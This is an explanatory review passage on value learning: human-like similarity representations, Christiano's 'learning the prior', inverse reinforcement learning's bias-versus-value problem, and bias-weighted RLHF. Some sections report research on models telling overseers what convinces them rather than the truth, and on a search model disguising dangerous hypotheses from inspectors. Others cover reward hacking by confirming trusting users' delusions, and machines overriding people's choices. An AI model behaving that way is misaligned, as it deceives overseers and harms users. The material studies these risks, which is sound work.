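Wynn and colleagues carried the idea over to values. Consider a learner that has seen people's ratings of two actions, $y_1$ and $y_2$, measured from the average, and has to predict the rating of a third. Under some simplifying assumptions, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ is the similarity of the new action to each of the known ones, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is the similarity of the known ones to each other. Suppose the two known actions are 40 and 20 points worse than average. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, the learner predicts that the new action is 24 points worse than average. If it puts $c_{\text{new}}$ at 0.2, it predicts only 8 points worse and may go ahead. An equally large mistake about $c_{\text{old}}$ would change the prediction to 33. It matters more to see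 how a new case relates to familiar ones than to see how the familiar ones relate to each other.

To test this, the researchers described 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and 200 others rated how similar the actions were. The learning agent got its similarity scores from one of 20 language models, and these scores stayed fixed. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of ten actions and received that action's ethical rating, with a little noise added, as its reward. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

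None of the language models' similarity scores were very close to people's, with rank correlations ranging from 0.06 to 0.40 (GPT-4 had the highest). The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other kinds of rating. The table shows, for some of the ten kinds of rating, how strongly a model's closeness to people correlated with the agent's results on the new actions. A bad action is one rated below 50.

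| What people rated | Average reward | Number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Effect on social status | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Agents with more human-like similarity scores usually chose better among actions they had never tried. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard, though Wynn and colleagues say this result was not statistically significant. Results during learning were more mixed. When the reward was morality, agents with more human-like scores earned more reward but also took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions just below the cutoff and far fewer that people rated as very bad.

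Gradually mixing people's similarity ratings into each model's scores improved the agent in every case. This is evidence against the idea that better language models are simply better at everything, including similarity. When the reward was morality, an agent using people's own similarity ratings took about 18 bad actions in 1,000 steps on the new actions, while an agent whose similarity scores reflected only the length of the descriptions took about 438.

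Current chat models may have less to gain. When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models play the game directly, by reading a list of earlier actions and their rewards, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral actions. The correlation between human-like similarity and average reward shrank to 0.10. The researchers attribute this to the models' earlier training on human preferences. After that training, a model has little left to learn from a few examples about what people disapprove of.

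The method did not save human effort in this experiment either. The 200 participants gave 28,000 similarity ratings, whereas 20 people could rate the morality of all 50 actions with only 1,000 ratings. Similarity ratings are worth the effort only if they serve many purposes, or if a model can learn people's sense of similarity from a sample of ratings and extend it to new items, as Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher model did for images.

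### Sharing concepts without sharing aims

In all these experiments, something other than the representation set the aim. Wynn and colleagues' agent avoided theft because people's ratings rewarded that. The formula for its predictions shows that the similarity scores contribute little to the aim. If someone reverses the sign of every rating, a prediction of 24 points worse than average becomes 24 points better than average, and nothing else changes. An agent that groups cruel acts exactly as people do would then seek out new kinds of cruelty as efficiently as it would otherwise have avoided them.

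In a control experiment close to this, Wynn and colleagues kept people's similarity ratings but rewarded the agent for choosing actions with long descriptions. The agent learned to do so, choosing actions with descriptions in the shorter half of the scale in only about 72 of 1,000 steps. They therefore call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for learning human values.

Human concepts may still be important, because a model that lacks people's concept of cruelty could misunderstand an instruction to avoid it. But a model can also learn concepts that people would not endorse on reflection. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that human-like representations may reflect or even amplify social biases in the data. If people tend to associate a certain accent with dishonesty, a model with their sense of similarity could generalize from one bad experience to everyone with that accent.

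The Human Inductive Bias Project, and related work called "NeuroAI for AI Safety", hope to go beyond concepts by studying how people come to be honest and to trust one another, and using the findings to train AI systems. The experiments with grids, photographs and rated actions give some support to the more modest claim that training can bring a model's concepts and expectations closer to people's. They do not show that a model can acquire honesty this way. Wynn and colleagues' agent learned to choose actions that people rate as honest, but only because it received those ratings as rewards. A convincing test would train two models on the same ratings, give only one of them a human-like way of learning, and see which stays honest when lying would bring more reward.

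## Asking people which hypotheses are plausible instead of which answers are right

The experiments with grids and photographs inferred people's expectations from small choices in narrow domains. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed asking people about their expectations more directly, so that AI systems could answer questions whose answers nobody can check. A program would search for written hypotheses about the world, people would judge how plausible each one is, and the best hypothesis would guide the answers. The case for this idea still rests almost entirely on argument.

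### Why a network's own prior might be dangerous

A neural network has a prior even though nobody writes it down. The prior depends on details of training, such as whether the procedure favours small weights or whichever solution is easiest to reach. It matters little when new questions resemble the training questions, but much more when developers train a model on questions with known answers and then ask it about things nobody can verify, such as the long-term effects of a plan.

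A model could do well in training by answering truthfully or by giving whatever answer its overseers would find convincing. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), Christiano worried in "Better priors as a safety problem" and a related essay that the second policy may be simpler for a network because it involves only things that people can check. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano on the proposal, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. If 50 of 10,000 training answers are wrong, an honest model will disagree with those 50, while a model that predicts what its overseers will accept can match all 10,000.

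Christiano also argued that a learner with a poor prior may do best by learning a better one first. For example, a learner might prefer short programs but have to write them in a clumsy language that repeats every character ten times. A program of 1,000 ordinary characters would then take 10,000. But the learner could first write an interpreter for a normal language. If the interpreter needs 200 ordinary characters, it takes 2,000 in the clumsy language, and the program can follow in its original 1,000. The learner will prefer this version because it totals only 3,000 characters. Christiano feared that in a neural network, a goal-directed system could take the interpreter's place and predict well only while doing so served some aim of its own. He thought it unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. Belrose and Pope drew a reassuring conclusion from the biases of networks, so there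 is disagreement even about whether those biases help or hurt.

### How the search would work

Suppose a developer has several years of forecasting questions with known outcomes and wants forecasts for the coming years. If there are only a few past and new questions, she can hire someone to study the record and answer the new ones. If there are too many new questions, that person can answer a random sample of them, and she can train a model on those answers to predict how the person would answer the rest. The model doesn't have to extrapolate from the past to the future, because the person has already done it.

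Nobody can study a record of billions of past examples. Christiano's solution is a text $z$ that summarizes the lessons from it, at first in a few pages of assumptions, trends and estimates. The text can express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects.

1. A program proposes a hypothesis $z$, and people judge how plausible it is without looking at the record.
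2. People take $z$ as true and say how probable it makes the known answer to each past question. They consider one question at a time.
3. The program searches for the hypothesis that scores best on both counts together.
4. People use this hypothesis to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

The score is

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

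where $P_H$ stands for people's judgements and the sum runs over past questions $x$ with known answers $y$. This is the rule by which the doctor updated her prior, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition. People can't judge every hypothesis that a program tries, so two more models learn to imitate their judgements of plausibility and their predictions. As the search moves on to new kinds of hypotheses, people judge some of those too, and the models train again.

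### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes (2021) gave the method its other name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and explained it using photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs look like but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the photographs with known labels is on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary network could learn that a lot of white in the lower half of a picture means "husky", and would then miss the huskies on grass.

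Compare the hypothesis that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog with the hypothesis that a husky is any picture with a lot of snow. Suppose people give the first a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 100,000. The snow rule fits the 100 labelled photographs slightly better, because a few other breeds also look like wolves. People who follow it give the correct label a probability of 99 per cent on each photograph, compared with 95 per cent for those who follow the description of the dog. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

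| | Wolf-like dog | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Log-likelihood of 100 labels | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | −9.7 | −12.5 |

The description of the dog scores 2.8 higher than the snow rule, which makes it about 16 times as probable. On fit alone, the snow rule would have scored 4.1 higher. People who use the description of the dog will recognise a husky on grass, and a model that imitates them can learn to do so too.

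But the result depends on the number of photographs. The dog hypothesis keeps a fixed lead of 6.9 in plausibility, while the snow rule gains 0.04 in fit with each photograph, so the snow rule scores higher from 168 photographs on. Barnes's example avoids this because her two hypotheses fit equally well. The human prior works best as a tie-breaker, so the search has to find a plausible description that fits about as well as the shortcut, perhaps by adding what distinguishes a husky from a malamute.

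### Fewer judgements, but harder ones

Asking people to label the new photographs wouldn't work, because they don't know what a husky is. But they do know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the weather. That judgement applies to every photograph of a husky, not just one as a label would. The method therefore needs fewer judgements to decide how a model extrapolates. It may not need fewer judgements overall, because people also have to try out hypotheses on many examples to train the models that imitate them.

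Judging hypotheses is harder than judging answers because people have to assess a whole account of a subject, including its implications for cases that nobody has listed. A mistake about a hypothesis can affect every answer that depends on it, much like a mistake in a ranking rule. But a developer adopts a ranking rule in advance, whereas the known answers count for or against each hypothesis. Christiano and Barnes both suggest making the task easier by asking people to compare two hypotheses instead of putting a number on each. In the husky example, it would be enough to know that people find one hypothesis 1,000 times as plausible as the other.

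### When nobody can read the hypothesis

A few pages can't hold everything a network learns from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that $z$ could be as large as a library if people had help from AI systems. In a debate, for instance, two models would argue in front of a human judge about what follows from $z$, quoting only the passages that matter. This seems workable for answering a single question, since someone who looks up a fact in an encyclopedia doesn't need to read the rest.

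In a later exchange with a reader, Christiano was less optimistic, expecting that a hypothesis able to compete with a neural network would be about as large as the network's weights and look a lot like them. Barnes considers using a network as the hypothesis, with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron indicates dog ears". People could then use parts of the network that they couldn't have described. For example, a blind person could hardly follow written instructions for finding an ear pixel by pixel, but could use a circuit labelled "floppy ears". No one knows whether such notes could convey all of a network's knowledge, especially in fields such as protein folding, where people have few intuitions.

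The hypothesis "copy the output of this big neural network" would defeat the purpose. It fits the known answers perfectly, but people would still have to trust the network's extrapolation. Barnes answers that people should find it less plausible than any hypothesis that makes the network's knowledge visible. But the copy will still score higher if the readable hypotheses fit noticeably worse and there are enough examples, by the same arithmetic as in the husky example.

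Even with AI help, people may find it much harder to judge a large hypothesis than to use it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a set of claims can be unlikely to all be true even when each one is likely. If a hypothesis makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If the claims are instead either all true or all false, that chance is 99 per cent. A judge therefore needs to know how the claims depend on one another, but people can consider only a few at a time.

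*Notes on Learning the Prior* summarises a discussion in which Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger asked whether judgements about small groups of claims might be enough. Judgements about pairs are not. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are both true a quarter of the time. All three are also true a quarter of the time, when the die shows 1. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. A dishonest debater could therefore use the figures for pairs to make an impossible hypothesis look plausible. Similar examples exist for larger groups.

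### Hypotheses that only look plausible

Goodhart's law applies to this search as well. The program looks for hypotheses that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly, so it will tend to find ones they overrate. The known answers provide some protection because, in Christiano's method, people make the predictions from the hypothesis, and a misleading hypothesis loses points whenever it leads them to a wrong answer. For example, if a note describes a boat detector as an ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs. If developers instead rewarded a model for accurate predictions with reasonable-sounding explanations, the explanations might have nothing to do with how it made the predictions.

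However, a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would give the right answer for every training photograph. People would have to notice that it responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the more worrying possibility that the model running the search might already have aims of its own, which would give it reason to make a dangerous hypothesis look safe to the tools people used to inspect it. The method would then work only if people could already solve the problem it was meant to solve.

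The last step, in which a model imitates people's answers, can also go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, imagined a model that trains on $N$ human answers, then answers $10N$ new questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. The model has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method controls only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he argued that developers can't look for such failures unless they can tell good answers from bad ones, which the method is meant to let them do.

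People's priors can be wrong too. Christiano at first treats them as reasonable and leaves correcting human error to later work. Enough known answers can overturn a mistaken prior, just as 168 photographs would overturn a sound one in the husky example. But the method is intended mainly for cases where rival hypotheses agree on every known answer and differ only where nobody can check. In those cases people's priors determine the outcome, so people with different priors would get different answers.

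### Few experiments

Christiano was excited about the idea in 2020, but wrote that his post was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work. Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and said in 2021 that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. In 2022, *Notes on Learning the Prior* left open whether researchers should give up on it and try to extract human-readable knowledge from networks directly.

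Experiments are still scarce. In June 2026, a reader commented that *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, closely resembled imitative generalisation. The reader considered imitative generalisation promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on the method itself.

Biddulph and colleagues improved a language model's instructions without changing its weights. A second model read the first one's answers and their rewards, then rewrote the instructions, and the program kept the versions that worked best. People could therefore read whatever the system learned. The researchers tried this on three tasks whose rewards they deliberately made easy to exploit. In one, the model earned more reward by agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions were to debunk such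 beliefs for sceptical users and confirm them for trusting ones.

Across the three tasks, instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating openly. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and colleagues found that removing the instructions' passages about cheating generally reduced cheating and improved the model's performance on the intended task.

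This is only a partial test of Christiano's idea, because the search considered only reward, with no human prior to guide it, and a language model removed the bad passages afterwards. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. The clean-up also missed passages that encouraged cheating without describing it. One was an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which looks like a matter of style but tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

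## Whether behaviour can reveal which tendencies are biases and which are values

In Christiano's method, people's priors determine which hypothesis is chosen when several fit every known answer equally well. A similar problem arises when a program is used to infer people's values from their behaviour, because behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how the person decides. If a man smokes every day, his behaviour alone doesn't show whether he enjoys smoking or keeps failing to quit.

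Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. The program looks for a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, that would explain what the person did. Most programs assume that people choose well apart from random slips. The standard version, Boltzmann rationality, is the formula for noisy choices that Harrison and colleagues used to measure priors. It makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, including its later consequences, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer slips. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model that reward models use. But a bias such as procrastination pushes a person in the same direction every time, so a program that treats it as random noise will eventually infer that the person values being late.

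### Four explanations of one smoker

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not limit what a person might want. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

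A man who smokes after every meal has two actions to choose from, and at least four pairs fit what he does.

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
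| Weak-willed | −1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward unless a craving interferes |

Most people who know him would probably choose the first or the last explanation. A helpful machine would buy him cigarettes under one explanation and hide them under the other.

Watching him for longer doesn't settle the matter. If he throws a packet away and says he wants to quit, the first three explanations can be extended to cover that too. If he is rational, he gets a reward for throwing the packet away and for saying those words. If he is perverse, he hates everything he does, including phoning his daughter. The problem remains even if the program already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They also apply an earlier theorem about how badly a machine could do if it acted without knowing the right reward function. Whatever course of action it follows,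 there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best course by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simpler explanations are no better

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. By this measure, the first three explanations are among the simplest, even though they look contrived, so the rule does not exclude them.

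Suppose the shortest program for everything the man would do is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, which might take 100 characters. The pair must therefore be at least 999,900 characters long, or the resulting program would be shorter than the shortest one. The perfectly rational pair needs only the behaviour program, an instruction to reward whatever it does and an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward. If these instructions add 200 characters, the pair is within 300 characters of the minimum. The indifferent and perverse pairs are about as short.

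Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify where the man's wants end and his errors begin. People draw this line differently from one culture to another, and even the order of questions can change how they describe their own values. Their argument that the opposite of the reasonable explanation is almost as simple doesn't depend on this conjecture, because adding two minus signs reverses both the planner and the reward function. Those few characters could still decide between the two explanations under a strict preference for short programs, but which explanation needs them depends on the programming language.

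The theorem is about behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might help. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this would require knowing what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody has the equivalent information for the human brain.

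People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are mistaken every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. These assumptions are called normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to decide or a plausible thing to want. A program also needs normative assumptions to tell biases from values, and researchers have proposed several.

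### Assuming particular biases

The most direct approach is to write known biases into the planner, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, \$110 tomorrow feels like \$55, so the person takes \$100 today. But \$110 in 31 days feels like \$3.44 and \$100 in 30 days feels like \$3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30.

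In one simulation, people walk through a small town to find something to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is a naive discounter, who doesn't foresee that the donuts will tempt her when they are close. Beth, a sophisticated discounter, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and random noise, and calculates how probable each one is given the route a person took. For example, Beth might have taken the longer route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

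In one test, the program was given data in which the same person chose donuts twice and the café once, and it inferred a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café, then asked them to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. The participants found temptation the most plausible explanation, so the program's inferences are similar to people's. This doesn't show that either are right, because the participants had no independent way of knowing Alice's tastes.

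The normative assumption here is that a person's real preferences are the ones she has before discounting, and that a nearby donut only tempts her to act against them. Someone who thinks nearby pleasures deserve extra weight could take the same trips as evidence that she loves donuts.

The list of biases also has to include the one that caused the behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes too late because she underestimated the work. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

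### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such lists by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts a person's moves. For training data, they simulated people who planned in six ways, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident planning, each with and without random noise. These twelve simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty.

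The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough on its own, because a perverse planner could also be consistent across tasks, so they tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, so that it could learn the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted its planning and the reward estimates together.

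The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column of the table shows how often the method predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls in the grid changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
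| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The method in the last row predicted the moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A developer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the worst one, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

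The learned planner lost some reward because the network plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the reward earned for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 per cent, from less than 90 per cent with either learned version. Even for a naive hyperbolic discounter, it was 96.1 per cent. They concluded that approximate planning loses more reward than learning the biases gains, but their figures support this only for demonstrators without random noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner sometimes earned less than 9 per cent, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9 per cent.

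The version that starts from an optimal planner assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other version requires knowing what people want in some of the tasks. Researchers can look this up in a simulation, but with real people they would presumably have to ask, which brings back the direct human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

A person may also choose badly because she is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that her choices improve over time, in that either her regret shrinks or she approaches Boltzmann rationality. It proves that some methods can then recover her preferences, but that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

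### Assuming that people make good use of limited thought

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that any list of biases will be complete, and point out that learning biases from data fails without some limit on the errors people can make. They propose resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. On this view, habits are useful because they save the effort of planning. Researchers can derive new biases from the assumption and test whether people have them. A program can represent the assumption as a prior that favours planners that do little computation.

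Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this may avoid the problem of reward functions that behaviour can't tell apart. It counts against the perverse smoker, who would have to work out the best action only to get the worst result. It also counts against the indifferent smoker, since a person who wants nothing has no reason to do anything complicated. But the smoker who wants exactly what he does at every moment passes the test easily, because choosing takes him hardly any thought. Ruling him out requires a further assumption about what people can plausibly want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with a shopper, whose purchases can't rule out that she valued precisely that sequence of purchases.

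Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea, that biases are optimal in the environment in which people evolved. They objected that it would be extremely hard to apply and that it equates what evolution selected for with what people want. Resource rationality doesn't have to make this claim about evolution, but it still assumes a norm, that what people would choose with more thought is closer to what they want. A program built on this norm gives more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation.

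### When a biased choice is more informative than a rational one

If a program does know how a person goes wrong, the errors can help it infer her preferences. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee will always choose tea, whether she likes it slightly more or far more. If she is Boltzmann-rational, how often she chooses tea depends on how strongly she prefers it. With $\beta = 1$, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 point more to her than coffee, and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 points more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some problems of this kind Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals everything about the reward, while rational behaviour reveals nothing.

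The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not she cared about speed. One who planned only three steps ahead overtook if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise. The program had to infer which of four sets of preferences a driver had. The short-sighted driver's behaviour removed about half of its uncertainty, and the far-sighted driver's removed less than 1 per cent.

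Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from rationality, each at many strengths, in a larger set of random decision problems. Each one except a form of loss aversion made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths. Many other settings made behaviour less informative, so the benefit depends on the bias and its strength.

When the program treated these biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because it never considers the large one further away. The program then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

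Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function to check whether it was inferred correctly. Their experiments therefore measure how much a correct model of a person's biases helps with that inference, but not how to tell whether the model is correct.

How close the model has to be is a question that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first show that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the program happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident. They then prove a more hopeful result. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred one, then

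$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\times\,(\text{error of the human model})$$

so halving the model's error halves the bound. The condition, which the constant $c$ measures, is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Many natural biases meet it, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that does not.

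The error term in this bound is the gap between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the person's true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't measure that gap, and so can't use the bound to choose among the four explanations for the smoker's behaviour.

Models can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

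### Giving less weight to feedback that looks biased

Most of this work concerns simulated agents in small worlds, but Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, applied the idea to preference pairs for language models. Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every pair, as if all judgements were equally reliable. In this method each pair gets its own:

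$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\tau - D_i)\big), \qquad \text{loss}_i = -\log\sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

$D_i$ is a language model's estimate of how likely it is that a bias led to the choice, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls as $D_i$ passes $\tau$. In the main experiment, $\tau$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A pair with an estimate of 0.3 gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, while one with an estimate of 0.5 gets 0.05 and hardly affects training.

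Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and marked the biased answer as chosen three times out of four, instead of collecting answers from people.

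If every pair has the same $\beta$, the biased answer gets the higher score because biased labels outnumber the unbiased one. The unbiased answer scores higher only if its label has more than three times the $\beta$ of a biased label. On a large dataset covering 29 biases, Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training, 1.8 per cent after ordinary training on the biased labels, and 67.6 per cent after training with individual weights. A smaller test had results in the same direction, but with only 21 questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

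It matters that the estimate is about the chosen answer rather than the question. In the smaller test, a version that rated only how far the question invited bias gave the unbiased answer 9.4 per cent of the time, no better than ordinary training, because it lowered the weight of good and bad answers to the same question alike.

The method works only for biases that the judge can recognise. In the large collection, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training for every bias on which the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time. The gain was at most one point for the four biases on which the judge was close to chance.

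The datasets specify which answer is unbiased, and the researchers used such answers to choose $k$ and $\tau$ for the large collection. They also used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the biases on which the judge's scores were backwards, and reversed those scores. Relying on these labels is unobjectionable for the Linda problem, because probability theory determines the correct answer. It is more questionable for the sunk cost fallacy, which is in the smaller dataset. A person who carries on with a failing project may be committing the fallacy or keeping a promise to colleagues, and a judge that always marks this choice as biased would remove such promise-keeping from the training data. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational.

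### Interpreting a choice and copying it

These methods use a bias to interpret choices, whereas the training methods that build in loss aversion use one to shape the model's own preferences. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example, a man turns down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100. If he weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a program that treats this as an error removes the factor, weighs his losses and gains equally, and accepts the bet for him because it is worth 5 dollars on average, while a program that has adopted his loss aversion declines it.

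Both programs can use the same loss-aversion figure of 2.25 and predict his choices equally well. If his loss aversion is a mistake, the first program helps him while the second repeats the mistake. But if it reflects what he values, the first program gambles with his money against his wishes.

Ranking rules mostly copy people's tendencies without interpreting them. For example, a program that ranks forum answers by votes reproduces whatever influenced the voters. The correction for posting time in the SHP data is a small step towards interpretation, because it treats part of an early comment's lead as an effect of timing. One could go further and model votes as a joint result of helpfulness, humour and visibility, but someone would have to decide whether humour is a distortion or part of what makes an answer good.

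Interpreting a person's behaviour carries another risk when a machine can act on its conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine treats its estimate of what a person wants as correct, and models the person as pursuing it badly, it can score higher by overriding the person's choices than by leaving them alone. Their formalism has no term for people's interest in deciding for themselves, so nothing in the machine's calculation would count against taking over.

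## Philosophical tests of whether a bias tracks value

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell biases from values, so a developer needs some other reason to trust a tendency before training a model on it. Philosophers and economists suggest testing whether people would keep the tendency after informed reflection, whether it is part of what they want or a mistake in pursuing it, whether it exists because it responds to what is valuable, and whether it would change if what is valuable changed.

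A ranking rule, such as the upvote rule, passes these tests if it picks out better answers, whatever the voters had in mind, but a decision bias, such as loss aversion, passes only if it expresses something the person cares about.

### What people would endorse on reflection

A thirsty person stops wanting to drink from a glass once she learns it contains poison. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, uses this case to explain why better-informed desires seem like better guides. Ideal-advisor theories build on this idea by holding that, roughly, something is good for a person if she would want it for her own life once she fully understood her situation and her alternatives.

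The philosopher Roderick Firth had proposed a related account of morality in 1952, based on the reactions of a fully informed, impartial observer. In 1986 Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser, so that what counts is what she would want for the actual person. This may differ from what she wants for herself. For example, someone who knows a city doesn't need a map, but would want her lost self to carry one.

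The man who turns down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 may not realise that a thousand such bets would leave him 5,000 dollars richer on average, and poorer only about 7 per cent of the time. If learning this changes his mind, his loss aversion fails the test, at least for small bets he can expect to be offered often. It passes if he replies that he would still hate every loss.

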